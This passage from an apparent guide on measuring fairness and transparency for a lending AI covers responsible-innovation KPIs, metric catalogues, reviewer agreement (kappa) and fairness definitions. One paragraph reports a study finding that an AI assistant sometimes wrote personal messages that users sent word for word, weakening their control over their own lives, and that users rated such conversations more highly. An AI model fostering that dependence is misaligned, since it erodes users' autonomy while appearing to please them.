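The result for social sustainability is more worrying. After the workshop, Kwee and colleagues' analysis linked this topic with the top score of 7, and they list it among the areas where staff thought the company was doing well or very well. But staff had discarded three of the four indicators, so the finding rests on four people's answers to one statement. A director who read only the summary would see a strength and wouldn't know that most of the indicators had been dropped.

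Scoring did reveal one weakness, in openness and transparency, which received some low marks. In an interview, the company agreed that it needed to tell suppliers and users more about how it produced and used nanomaterials. Self-assessment can work when people will admit a problem and the relevant indicator is still on the list.

Kwee and colleagues also conclude, more broadly, that indicators of responsibility and business indicators "may even be potentially aligned". They used correspondence analysis, which places topics with similar patterns of scores close together on a map. Openness appeared near customers, for example, and diversity near sales and technology. However, they acknowledge that the method does not show the direction of these associations. A company reviewing its existing KPIs needs to know whether a given business KPI supports a value or works against it, and this method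 cannot show that.

### The same exercise in seven research organisations

Co-Change, a later EU project, repeated the exercise with research institutes and research funders. *Assessment of Added Value of RRI Based on Co-Change Labs and KPIs* (Yaghmaei and Wiarda, 2021) describes how seven teams, called labs, chose from a list of 47 indicators of responsible innovation. The labs could also add their own indicators, and they divided 100 points among their clusters of indicators. A single person did all of this in four of the seven labs.

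One lab at the Austrian Institute of Technology worked on the ethics of machine learning, including facial recognition and the analysis of phone location data. It selected 14 of the 47 indicators. It chose four of the five on diversity and gender equality, but only one of the ten on engagement and neither of the two on public and ethical issues. It still gave 25 points to a cluster called "Ethics" and 20 to one called "Stakeholders", so a cluster's name and weight are evidently a poor guide to which indicators it contains.

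The seven labs had 14 opportunities to choose an indicator on public and ethical issues and took one. With the nanomedicine company included, the figure is one in 16. Choices on other neglected topics varied more. The seven labs took only three of 28 opportunities to choose an indicator on environmental sustainability, whereas the nanomedicine company had kept all four of its own.

Six of the seven labs chose the statement that the design process actively includes societal values such as privacy and safety, and the seventh wrote its own version. The nanomedicine company appears to have rejected it, since it kept no indicator about process under social sustainability. The statement is easy to agree with because it doesn't define "actively" or require anyone to show that the values affected the product.

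In *Comparative analysis of the Co-Change Labs* (Wiarda, Yaghmaei and Ampolini, 2022), the labs scored themselves on two sets of measures. On the KPIs that the labs had selected, most scores barely moved over four months and some fell, even though lab managers described various changes they had made. On 15 indicators that the researchers had selected, the averages rose over about 20 months. On a scale of 1 to 5, awareness of responsible innovation went from 3.0 to 3.7, its implementation from 2.8 to 3.4 and its assessment from 2.4 to 3.1.

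The second period was five times as long as the first, so the rise doesn't show that outsiders choose better indicators. The earlier averages also include a low-scoring lab that joined late and has no later score, which makes the rise look slightly larger than it was.

Some managers explained the flat scores differently, saying they had learned more about responsibility and become stricter judges of their own work. If they were right, a falling score can mean that an organisation is getting worse or that it is getting better at noticing its faults, and readers can't tell which from the scores alone. Lab managers also tended to choose and score KPIs by intuition.

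In *Responsible Innovation and Organisational Change*, Varlami (2021) interviewed lab managers and representatives between the two rounds and concluded that the KPIs helped participants reflect even where nothing changed. She also found that conflicting interests and a shortage of resources left some groups, including end users, under-represented.

### Who should decide what is relevant

Managers are well placed to judge whether an indicator applies to their product and whether they can get the data, but less well placed to decide alone whether it matters, because nobody will hold them to an indicator they have dropped. Wiarda and colleagues recommend that a wider group of stakeholders help choose and score the KPIs, with support from specialists in KPIs and ethics. Van de Poel and colleagues see advantages in letting a company monitor itself, since this is easier to arrange and may leave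 the company more willing to learn, but they too want some external accountability. Without it, outsiders may suspect window-dressing, particularly if the company publishes only good news.

The lender can let its managers do the first sort on two conditions. First, they should record a reason for every "no", distinguishing "this does not apply to us" from "we have no data" and "this is not a priority". Second, if the sort leaves a value or criterion without an indicator, they should have to consult the applicants who helped write the criteria. The second condition would have made the nanomedicine company discuss public and ethical issues before leaving them out.

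### Measures that others have published

After checking its own KPIs, the lender can look for published measures to cover what they miss. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures from 257 computing papers for assessing whether AI systems follow 11 ethical principles. For each measure, it records which part of the system the measure examines, what could go wrong there and what harm could follow. For example, a comparison of approval rates examines the model's output. It can show that one group systematically gets fewer approvals, and the harm is that people in that group miss out on loans.

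About 90% of the measures belong to just four of the principles:

| Principle | Number of measures | Share of all 791 | What the measures mostly examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% | The model or its output (87.5%) |
| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% | The model or its output (67.7%) |
| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% | The data (63.4%) |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6% | How people interact with the output (96.4%) |
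| The other seven | 79 | About 10% | How people interact with the output (62.0%) |

A few measures count towards more than one principle. The other seven principles are freedom and autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence, solidarity, dignity, sustainability and responsibility. An organisation that picks its values from what it can already measure will therefore tend to end up with fairness, transparency, privacy and trust. The shares reflect what computer scientists have worked on and probably what is easy to compute, since a researcher with a data set and a model can calculate a fairness measure without meeting anyone the model affects.

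Of the measures, 57.3% examine the model and 42.6% examine its output, with some covering both. Only 16.2% examine the data and 25.4% the interaction between people and the output. Measures of the whole system are rare and mostly concern energy use and emissions. This matters to the lender because components that each work well can still cause harm when combined. The model might give the right reason for a refusal and the letter-writing software might write clear sentences, but if the software picks the wrong reason from the model's list, the applicant gets a clear but false explanation.

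Most of the papers also give little guidance on interpreting results. Only 213 of the measures (26.9%) had an explicit standard for interpreting them, and few of those came with a discussion of what threshold to use. For fairness, the usual standard is equality between groups, which real systems seldom achieve exactly, so practitioners use rules of thumb. For transparency, the standards include that good explanations should be "sparse" or "stable". A lender that wanted the explanations in its letters to be sparse would still have to decide how many reasons a letter may contain.

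Rismani and colleagues found that none of the 257 papers empirically traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. Many of the papers give preventing harm as their motive, and the measures may well help with that, but the connection is an assumption. A lender that improves its figures in a test has not yet shown that any applicant is better off. It could go further than those papers by contacting a sample of refused applicants some months later to find out whether they understood the decision and how it affected them.

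Many of the measures also capture only one point in time, although harm often builds up gradually. None of the papers discussed how to use its measures for long-term monitoring, though a few tracked energy use or emissions throughout training and deployment. Another 137 measures (17.3%) rely on what people say about their own perceptions, such as trust, which may not match how good the system is. Rismani and colleagues found it hard to tell which harms these measures indicate.

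The review's main database search ended in August 2023 and covered peer-reviewed work, so it misses many newer measures, especially for general-purpose language models. One researcher did most of the classification, after agreeing on the first 100 measures with a colleague. These limits affect the exact percentages more than the overall pattern. The collection is still a good place to look for measures for a loan-approval model, which is an older and more specialised kind of system. Rismani and colleagues have published the full data set with an interactive chart.

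The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, offers another starting point in its online Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI, which includes the entry on the VDE standard. The catalogue separates metrics, such as a formula for comparing groups, from tools, which include software, standards, guidelines and training material. Visitors can filter entries by aim, such as fairness or transparency. Outside organisations can submit entries, and the OECD does not endorse what it lists. An entry therefore shows that a metric exists and roughly what it is for, so the lender still has to read the original work.

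For each measure it might borrow, the lender should note which part of the system the measure examines, what result would be bad and who that result would harm. If the source does not define a bad result, the lender will have to set its own threshold. The lender will also have to test whether the measure captures the value in its own setting, since even a widely used measure may not.

### The lender's six KPIs

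The lender's managers already follow six KPIs: loan volume, default rate, time to decision, complaints, staff overrides and refusals sent with reasons. The review sorts them by how they relate to fairness and transparency:

| KPI | Result of the review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals sent with reasons | Already tracks a value | Shows that applicants receive an explanation, though not that it is correct or clear |
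| Complaints | Would track a value if split by group | Could show that one group has more problems than the other |
| Staff overrides | Would track a value if split by group | Could show that staff treat the groups differently |
| Default rate | Pulls against a value | The lender can lower it by refusing people who would have repaid |
| Time to decision | Pulls against a value | Careful checks and corrections make it worse |
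| Loan volume | Irrelevant to these two values | The total does not show who gets the loans |

The share of refusals sent with reasons is the only one of the six measures that tracks a value without changes, and it does so weakly. It is evidence that the lender gave reasons, but it could be 100% even if every letter gave the wrong reason.

The lender should calculate complaints per refusal for each group, because a larger group will produce more complaints even if the lender treats everyone alike. It should also separate complaints about wrong data from those about rude staff or slow payments. Even then, a low complaint rate would not prove that applicants understood their letters.

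The direction of an override matters as much as the applicant's group. If staff overturn 50 of the model's refusals in group A and 50 of its approvals in group B, the KPI shows 100 overrides, the same total as if both kinds were spread evenly across the groups. Splitting the overrides by group and direction shows that staff changed decisions in favor of applicants in group A and against applicants in group B.

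The default rate is the hardest case. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 borrowers default, a rate of 5%. The lender tightens its rules and refuses the 100 who look riskiest, of whom 20 would have defaulted. It now has 900 borrowers and 30 defaults, so the rate falls to 3.3%. But 80 people who would have repaid no longer get a loan, and the KPI leaves them out because it covers only people who received one. If most of the 80 belong to group B, the KPI has improved while that group has borne most of the harm.

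The lender cannot drop this KPI, because too many defaults would put it out of business and a loan that someone cannot repay also harms the borrower. It would do better to pair the KPI, as in the TU Delft approach, with the share of creditworthy applicants the model refuses in each group. Managers would then see both kinds of mistake together, and would have to explain a lower default rate if it came with more wrongful refusals.

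The conflict over time to decision is easier to reduce. Applicants benefit from a quick answer, but the lender has to reopen a case when an applicant reports a wrong entry in her file. If time is still measured from her original application, every correction lengthens the average, which gives staff a reason to discourage such requests. The lender can measure time only up to the first decision and time corrections separately. It should also exclude cases that staff have chosen to examine more closely, or report them separately.

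Loan volume needs no change if the model makes the decisions and the volume target does not influence how the lender sets up the model. If staff could meet the target by prioritizing large loans, and applicants in group B tended to ask for smaller ones, this KPI would also conflict with fairness. The label "irrelevant" therefore depends on how the lender works now, and the record should include the reason for it.

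### What the lender still lacks

Comparing the six KPIs with the four criteria shows where the gaps are. The last row covers respect, which the lender might add after talking to applicants.

| What the lender wants to know | What its KPIs offer | Published measures to look at | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether both groups have the same chance of approval | Nothing, although it has every decision on file | The impact ratio | A view on which differences the lender can justify |
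| Whether creditworthy applicants face refusal equally often in both groups | The default rate, which covers only people who got a loan | Comparisons of error rates between groups | Repayment records for applicants whom the model would refuse |
| Whether refused applicants can understand the main reason | The number of letters sent | Measures of how faithful an explanation is to the model; questions on whether people feel they understand | A test with readers, and a check of the letters themselves |
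| Whether they can find a mistake and get it corrected | Complaints, if staff mark those about wrong data | None that obviously fits | Test letters based on deliberate errors; the dates and outcomes of corrections |
| Whether applicants feel respected | Complaints about how the lender treated them | Scales on whether people feel treated as less than human | A version that suits loan refusals |

Borrowing published measures for the letters takes some work. One in Rismani and colleagues' collection tests an explanation by hiding the features it lists as influential and checking how far the model's performance drops. This could show that the lender's software has identified the real reasons for its decisions, but it doesn't test the letter itself. Another measures whether people agree with the statement "I understand the process by which the decision was made". This is closer to testing what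 the applicant understands, but it records only whether people feel they understand. The lender could use the first measure to check the model's reasons and keep its own test with readers for the letters.

The respect scale comes from research on medical AI. Being treated as an object may mean something different in that setting than it does to someone refused a loan, so the lender would have to test the questions on refused applicants before relying on the answers.

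Comparing approval rates between groups will be easiest, because the lender already has all the decisions and only needs to sort them by group. Finding out whether people can get mistakes corrected will take the most original work, because no KPI or published measure on the lender's list can replace the test letters that contain deliberate errors.

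## Deciding between numbers and judgement

The lender still doesn't know whether refused applicants understand their letters, can get a mistake corrected, or feel respected. To find out, it can count something or have someone examine the cases and judge them. It will probably need both, but it has to decide which to rely on for each criterion.

### Four questions

1. *Is there a countable event that people agree expresses the criterion?* A refusal is easy to count. A disrespectful letter is not, because readers will disagree about which letters are disrespectful.
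2. *Are there enough cases?* If 70 of 100 sampled letters are adequate, the true share is probably within about nine percentage points of 70%. If 7 of 10 are, the margin is about 28 points, and the lender would learn more from studying the ten letters closely.
3. *Does the event's meaning change with context?* If staff overrule 40 refusals, they may have corrected 40 mistakes or done favours for 40 acquaintances.
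4. *What decision will the result serve?* To notice a change across thousands of cases, the lender needs a number. To improve a bad letter, it needs to know what is wrong with it.

The right choice between numbers and judgement can differ even within one value. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) gives the example of safety. Survival rates show the risk of dying from a disease, but mental safety is far harder to quantify.

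There is often plenty to count when measuring privacy. If the criterion is that staff open an applicant's file only when their work requires it, the lender's logs record every opening. But an officer who opens her neighbour's file may be handling the application or prying. The lender can use the logs to find openings by people with no role in the case, and someone then has to ask them why they opened the file. Serious leaks are hopefully too rare for a rate to mean much, so the lender should investigate each one.

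The lender has 10,000 test decisions for measuring fairness, but people disagree about which comparison between the groups matters. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that a lender could compare approval rates, true positive rates or false positive rates, and that in virtually all cases no model can do best on every such measure at once. Calculating them all doesn't settle which should count most, so choosing the comparison takes judgement.

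Autonomy is harder to measure. If the lender's website suggests a smaller loan and 90% of applicants accept, they may have been well advised or they may have been pressured. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that an AI assistant might weaken people's control over their own lives. One sign was that the assistant wrote entire personal messages that users then appeared to send word for word. The paper found severe potential for such harm in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of this potential. A company that used satisfaction to measure autonomy could therefore mistake a loss of autonomy for a gain. Sharma and colleagues had to judge what to look for before they could count these conversations.

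Dignity has hardly any countable events that most people would accept. *Laypeople's Attitudes* used a survey instead.

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) asked people about two statements: that hiring or bail decisions in their country treat candidates or defendants with respect, and that these decisions consider their dignity. Answers to the two were highly consistent (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89, where 1 is the maximum), so participants apparently took them to mean much the same thing. But they were rating decisions in general, and someone who has been refused a loan may see things differently. The lender should start by talking to refused applicants and reading their complaints.

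### What each kind of evidence can show

The lender can choose from seven main kinds of evidence. One is review against a rubric, a set of written instructions for assigning a score or label.

| Evidence | Example | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts from logs | Correction requests per month | How often something happens | Why it happens, or anything the system does not record |
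| Statistical tests | Whether chance could explain a gap in approval rates | Whether a difference is probably real | Whether it is unfair or large enough to matter |
| Surveys | Whether applicants agree that the letter treated them with respect | How common a view is among those who reply | What people meant by their answers, or what the others think |
| Interviews | What applicants did after a refusal | Reasons, and problems nobody had thought of | How common they are |
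| Expert review against a rubric | Whether sampled letters are adequate | Qualities that no log records | How applicants experience the letters |
| Document checks | Whether the yearly review of the letters took place | Whether someone did the work, and what they considered | Whether applicants benefited |
| Complaints read as text | What applicants say went wrong | Harm in people's own words | The experience of those who do not complain |

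The same material can inform both numbers and judgement. An analyst can count complaints and see that they doubled in March, then read them and see that most of the new ones concern a single confusing sentence.

Researchers also match the method to the property they are studying. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that studies combining quantitative and qualitative evidence used closed questions as much as purely quantitative studies did, but relied much more on interviews to find out whether an explanation was relevant to the user's task.

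### The argument over objective data

The Tech KPI Working Group wants KPIs to rest on clear, objective data and advises companies to avoid, as far as feasible, subjective information that nobody can verify. It does so with good reason, since two managers may score their company's fairness differently, but anyone who counts the refusals in group B should get the same total. The Group also accepts KPIs that rest on judgement, however, such as its yearly policy review.

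The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has made the fullest recent argument on the other side. In a podcast interview with Yascha Mounk, *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*, he accepts that some metrics are biased. But he thinks a perfectly objective metric that "only tracks easily countable features" is a deeper problem, because it shifts public attention towards those features.

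Nguyen takes his explanation from the historian Theodore Porter. A professor's written comments on an essay are detailed, but people in other departments may not understand them, and nobody can add up thousands of them. Letter grades are easy to understand and combine, but only because they leave out the context. Nguyen therefore doubts that a better metric would solve the problem, because losing detail is what makes a metric useful to a large institution.

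He also thinks metrics are bad at capturing what varies a lot from case to case. He borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, in which a healthy knee means one thing to an Olympic athlete and another to someone who just wants to walk without pain. A clear refusal letter may likewise mean something different to an accountant than to someone applying for a first loan. Monsonís-Payá, Iñigo and Blok (2023) warn in *Participation in monitoring and evaluation for RRI* that misused quantitative indicators in research policy can displace an organisation's goals and oversimplify complex tasks.

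Mounk replies that critics should compare a metric with the available alternatives, not with perfection. He argues that the SAT, an American university entrance test, disadvantages some groups, but less than personal statements do, for which rich parents can buy tutoring and impressive experiences. Similarly, if the lender stopped tracking approval rates because they miss part of what fairness means, and relied on managers' impressions instead, it might find unequal treatment harder to detect.

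*EEFA* (2026), which proposes a framework for evaluating the ethics of AI agents, also rejects the objection that ethics is too subjective to measure reliably. It argues that reliability depends on a well-specified rubric, not on the concept itself. This argument is incomplete because a reliable rubric can still measure the wrong thing. Reviewers could agree almost perfectly on whether a letter contains the word "sorry", but a rubric that defined respect that way would be nearly worthless. The framework's rubric also still needs testing with real raters.

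*The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (2025) argues for making metrics reliable because regulation and policy-making depend partly on quantification. Leaving everything to experts would not avoid the problem either. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp discuss Z-Inspection, in which a large interdisciplinary group assesses an AI system, and ask what the experts base their choices on and how they could justify them.

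Nguyen doesn't want to abolish metrics, and in Science Friday's *We're All Being Played By Metrics* (2026) he calls pure hatred of them an easy way out. He told Mounk that body mass index is a terrible goal for one person's health but a useful alarm for a whole country, because a sudden jump is a reason to investigate. The lender could treat many of its figures this way. If complaints from group B jump, it should read them before deciding what the increase means.

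### When a judgement becomes a number

A judgement is still subjective when someone expresses it as a number. Suppose a reviewer notes that a letter gives the right reason, but too vaguely for the applicant to act on. That note is qualitative evidence. If she only scores the letter 4 out of 7 for clarity, she has made the same judgement, but nobody else can tell what was wrong or how to fix it.

The scores that staff gave their own companies in the PRISMA project were judgements of this kind, and so are A to G grades. Even the Tech KPI Working Group suggests that a company could score a partly achieved KPI at 75% or 50%. Someone has to judge how much credit to give for partial achievement, so the percentage is less exact than it looks.

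In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) give an example of what a score leaves out. They held workshops with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India, who evaluated AI-generated images of their own cultures. One Sri Lankan participant gave an image two out of five, and said that some of the children wore normal Sri Lankan clothes, but the mother looked somewhat European and a boy seemed to be wearing a sari.

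A participant in Pakistan objected for a different reason. Every man in a set of images had a beard, although many Pakistani men don't. Each image was plausible on its own, but together they suggested a Western stereotype. If that participant had also given a score of two out of five, a developer who saw only the scores would not know that the two problems needed different solutions.

Qadri and colleagues still consider simple measures useful in some cases. They suit questions with fairly clear answers, such as whether an image correctly shows the Lotus Tower, Sri Lanka's tallest structure. Judging whether a street scene feels right depends on knowledge that people may struggle to put into words. Some participants could only say that an image had the wrong "vibe", a problem that a written rubric would probably also miss.

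Averaging survey answers loses still more information. If half of refused applicants answer 1 out of 7 for respect and the other half answer 7, the mean is 4, the same as if everyone had answered 4. The lender should report how many people chose each answer, separately for groups A and B, and ask at least some respondents to explain their answers.

Still, nobody can compare 1,000 written comments at a glance. Mounk observes that even people who avoid numbers invent substitutes for them. American academics write long letters of recommendation, but readers check whether the last line says "recommend", "strongly recommend" or "enthusiastically recommend". Nguyen answers that in admissions he often uses such phrases for a rough first sort, then ignores them and reads the letters to decide. If the lender stores each reviewer's comments with the score, it can likewise sort by score and then decide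 from the comments.

### Two reviewers and 100 letters

Before relying on a rubric, the lender needs to know its *reliability*, in this case whether different reviewers reach the same verdicts. Suppose two reviewers independently judge the same 100 refusal letters:

| | Reviewer 2: adequate | Reviewer 2: inadequate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1: adequate | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Reviewer 1: inadequate | 10 | 20 | 30 |
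| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 80% of the letters, but some of that agreement could be luck. Each reviewer calls 70% of the letters adequate. If they assigned verdicts at random at that rate, both would say "adequate" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the letters and "inadequate" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree on 58% by chance.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement that the reviewers achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

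kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these reviewers' agreement was about halfway between the two.

There is no settled view on whether 0.52 is good enough. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently observers classify broken upper arms, uses a well-known scale on which 0.52 is "moderate", but it calls the categories arbitrary. On the scale in *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, 0.52 is "weak". The figure is also uncertain, because with 100 letters the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.71.

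Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two raters agree on 90 of 100 items, and each gives the more common verdict to 90 items. They would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, lower than for the lender's reviewers.

Kappa can be negative even when annotators usually agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rating the form of legal summaries gave identical ratings 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11 because almost every rating was a 4 or a 5. The lender should therefore publish the full table of verdicts along with kappa.

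*Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), a paper on labelled data in education, advises against using kappa as a mechanical pass mark. It suggests using kappa to find where raters disagree and what the rubric leaves unclear. For the lender, that means going through the 20 disputed letters.

It should first check whether one reviewer is stricter. Here neither is, because each rejected ten letters that the other accepted. If Reviewer 1 had accepted all 20 disputed letters and Reviewer 2 had rejected them, kappa would be almost the same, at 0.55, but the reviewers would need to agree on how strict to be.

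The reviewers should then explain their verdicts. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026) traced disagreements between raters to causes such as overlapping definitions and unclear boundaries. The lender might find that one reviewer accepts any letter with the correct reason, while the other also asks whether the applicant could act on it. The lender should then list correctness and usefulness to the applicant as separate questions in the rubric.

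After revising the rubric, the lender should have both reviewers independently judge a new sample of letters, because they could repeat their agreed answers on the old ones. *What About Emotions?* (2025), in which people labelled emotions in app reviews, used repeated rounds like this and required a kappa of at least 0.60 for each pair of raters.

Raters may disagree however clear the rubric is. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a tutor's hint that one expert considers effective support and another considers giving away the answer. They warn that making raters talk until they reach a target level of agreement may erase a legitimate difference of opinion. When raters disagree in this way about a letter, the lender should keep both verdicts and ask management and the applicants who helped write the criteria what a refused applicant is entitled to.

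The tolerable level of disagreement also depends on the decision. Both reviewers found 70% of the letters adequate, so either would give management the same overall figure. But if the lender rewrites every letter that its reviewer rejects, the choice of reviewer affects 20 of the 100 applicants. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove the reviewers right, because two loan officers might both accept jargon that applicants can't follow. All of this also applies when one rater is an AI model.

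### Using interviews and counts together

Suppose the lender interviews 15 refused applicants and learns that several gave up on correcting a mistake because the letter didn't say which credit agency had supplied the wrong entry. It can then count how many letters omit the agency's name and track how many applicants ask for corrections. If requests later fall, more interviews could show whether there are fewer mistakes or people have stopped trying. The first two steps resemble what *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) calls an *exploratory sequential* design, in which interviews are followed by a survey based on them.

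Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* to study the algorithms that set pay and allocate work for Uber drivers in the UK. They worked for two years with drivers and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. In a session with 15 drivers, they showed simple graphs of work data and asked for reactions.

The drivers objected that Uber counted working time only from when they accepted a job until they dropped off the passenger. They doubted that Uber took just 25% of fares, and they complained about long waits and unpredictable pay. The researchers turned these concerns into measures and applied them to 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers, who had obtained their records under data protection law.

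From 2020 to 2024, Uber drivers' average pay before costs was £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition of working time, but £15.98 with waiting time included, as an employment tribunal had ruled it should be.

In 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber's mean cut stayed at 25%, as the company maintained, but its median cut rose to 29%, and it took more than half of some fares. The researchers had looked beyond the average because of the drivers' suspicions. Of the 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards.

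Binns and colleagues tested the complaint about unpredictable pay by training a model on one year's trips and using it to predict pay in the next. They scored it with R-squared, where 1 is a perfect prediction and a negative score is worse than always guessing the average. The model scored 0.84 when predicting 2022 from 2021, −54 when predicting 2023 from 2022, and 0.89 when predicting 2024 from 2023. The last score suggests that drivers could learn the new pattern in time.

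The researchers then discussed the figures with drivers and Worker Info Exchange, which led them to compare drivers who had lost pay with the rest. Hours and experience made no clear difference, but drivers who had kept or increased their pay tended to accept more jobs. The drivers were volunteers who may have had more problems with Uber than most, and the researchers could not separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand or in the number of drivers.

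Those discussions led to more data analysis, whereas *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) used formal interviews to explain a puzzling result. Medical experts had written explanations that followed similar patterns, but their reliability ratings for AI-generated explanations didn't fit with what they had written. The researchers showed the experts these results and asked them to explain the mismatch.

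A team can also start with counts and use them to decide what to ask people. In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce*, Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues (2026) studied a technology company that was introducing a generative AI search tool for HR questions alongside its old system. They used patterns in the search logs to design a survey of 25 employees, then used the survey to plan ten interviews. The logs recorded what people searched for, but not why they chose one system over the other.

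In the survey, 13 of the 25 employees said they rarely or never clicked on the sources behind the AI's answers. Yet the interviews suggested that checking sources helped employees come to trust the AI. Both could be true if people check only when they have doubts. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.92 for the new tool and 3.72 for the old one, a gap that five people could produce by each changing their rating by one point. Ali and colleagues therefore treat the survey as descriptive rather than representative of the workforce.

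The logs came from six countries, including Egypt and the Netherlands, and the survey from six others, including Germany and India. The survey therefore couldn't directly explain what employees in the logs had done. The lender can avoid this problem by interviewing people from the group whose figures it wants to explain. If correction requests from group B fall, it needs to interview applicants in group B, including some who never asked for a correction.

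## Choosing fairness metrics

The lender's easiest fairness test is to compare the two groups' approval rates, but six definitions cover the main ideas of fairness, and a model can meet one and fail the others.

Two of the metrics require the lender to know which applicants would repay, including those the model refuses. Suppose the model is tested on 10,000 past applicants who all received loans before it existed, so the lender knows who repaid. "Approved" then means the model would have approved them.

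| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Would repay | 4,200 | 2,000 |
| Approved, would repay | 3,360 | 1,600 |
| Approved, would default | 240 | 200 |
| Refused, would repay | 840 | 400 |
| Refused, would default | 1,560 | 1,800 |

The share of a group that would repay is its *base rate*, which is 70% for group A and 50% for group B.

### Six definitions

In the formulas below, P(approved | A) is the probability of approval for someone in group A. Any further condition after the bar narrows the group, for example to members who would repay.

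*Demographic parity* requires equal approval rates:

P(approved | A) = P(approved | B)

The idea is that credit should reach both groups equally, perhaps because past injustice caused the differences between them, or because nobody trusts the records that seem to justify unequal treatment. Rismani and colleagues point out that unequal approvals can also do harm by reinforcing stereotypes. The *impact ratio* expresses the same comparison as a single number, with 1 meaning parity:

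impact ratio = P(approved | B) / P(approved | A)

Neither measure takes repayment into account. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 70% of group A and 50% of group B, giving an impact ratio of 0.71, which is lower than the 0.75 of the lender's imperfect model.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, set out two definitions that a perfect model would meet. *Equal opportunity* requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups:

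P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B)

This probability is the *true positive rate* (TPR). The idea is that people who would keep their side of the bargain deserve the same chance, whichever group they belong to. *Equalised odds* adds the same requirement for people who would not repay:

P(approved | would default, A) = P(approved | would default, B)

This second probability is the *false positive rate* (FPR). Under equalised odds, approval may be related to group membership only through repayment. Hardt, Price and Srebro add that the definition penalises models that work well only for the majority.

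*Predictive parity* starts from the decision and looks at what happens afterwards:

P(would repay | approved, A) = P(would repay | approved, B)

This is the model's *precision*, or positive predictive value (PPV). Equal precision is meant to ensure that an approval means the same thing in both groups, so that a loan officer has no reason to be more suspicious of an approved applicant from group B.

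All these measures compare groups, so they can miss unfair treatment of one person. *Individual fairness*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires a model to treat similar people similarly. A simple version is:

|s(x) − s(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Here s(x) is the model's score for applicant x, from 0 to 1, and d(x, y) measures how much applicants x and y differ in ways that ought to matter for a loan. If d(x, y) is 0.05, their scores may differ by at most 0.05.

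The hard part is deciding which differences between applicants should matter, such as whether one of them spent a year out of work through illness. The World Economic Forum notes that some societies link creditworthiness to community trust and social standing, and others only to a person's own financial behaviour. The cut-off causes a further problem because it separates applicants with similar scores. If it is 0.60, an applicant who scores 0.61 gets the loan and one who scores 0.59 does not.

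The lender can't check individual fairness from group totals. A cheap partial test is to take real applications, change only the details that reveal the applicant's group, and count how often the decision changes. The other measures follow directly from the table:

| Measure | Group A | Group B | What someone could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 3,600 / 6,000 = 60% | 1,800 / 4,000 = 45% | The model disadvantages group B (impact ratio 0.75) |
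| True positive rate | 3,360 / 4,200 = 80% | 1,600 / 2,000 = 80% | The model treats the groups alike |
| False positive rate | 240 / 1,800 = 13.3% | 200 / 2,000 = 10% | Group A gets the benefit of the doubt more often |
| Precision | 3,360 / 3,600 = 93.3% | 1,600 / 1,800 = 88.9% | The model is more lenient towards group B |

The model therefore satisfies equal opportunity but fails demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity. These failures don't all suggest unfairness to the same group, since group A could cite the precision figures in a complaint.

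### Why the measures conflict

A better model would not remove the conflict. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) examined tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend and proved that several fairness criteria cannot all hold when the groups' base rates differ. The proof uses an identity that links the measures within any one group. Below, p is the base rate and N is the number of applicants.

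1. Of the applicants, pN would repay, and the model approves TPR × pN of them.
2. The other (1 − p)N would default, and the model approves FPR × (1 − p)N of them.
3. A share PPV of those approved repay and a share 1 − PPV default, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV approved defaulters for every approved repayer.
4. It follows that FPR × (1 − p)N = (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR × pN.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives:

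FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The identity holds for both of the lender's groups:

- Group A: 0.7/0.3 × 240/3,360 × 0.8 = 0.133
- Group B: 0.5/0.5 × 200/1,600 × 0.8 = 0.100

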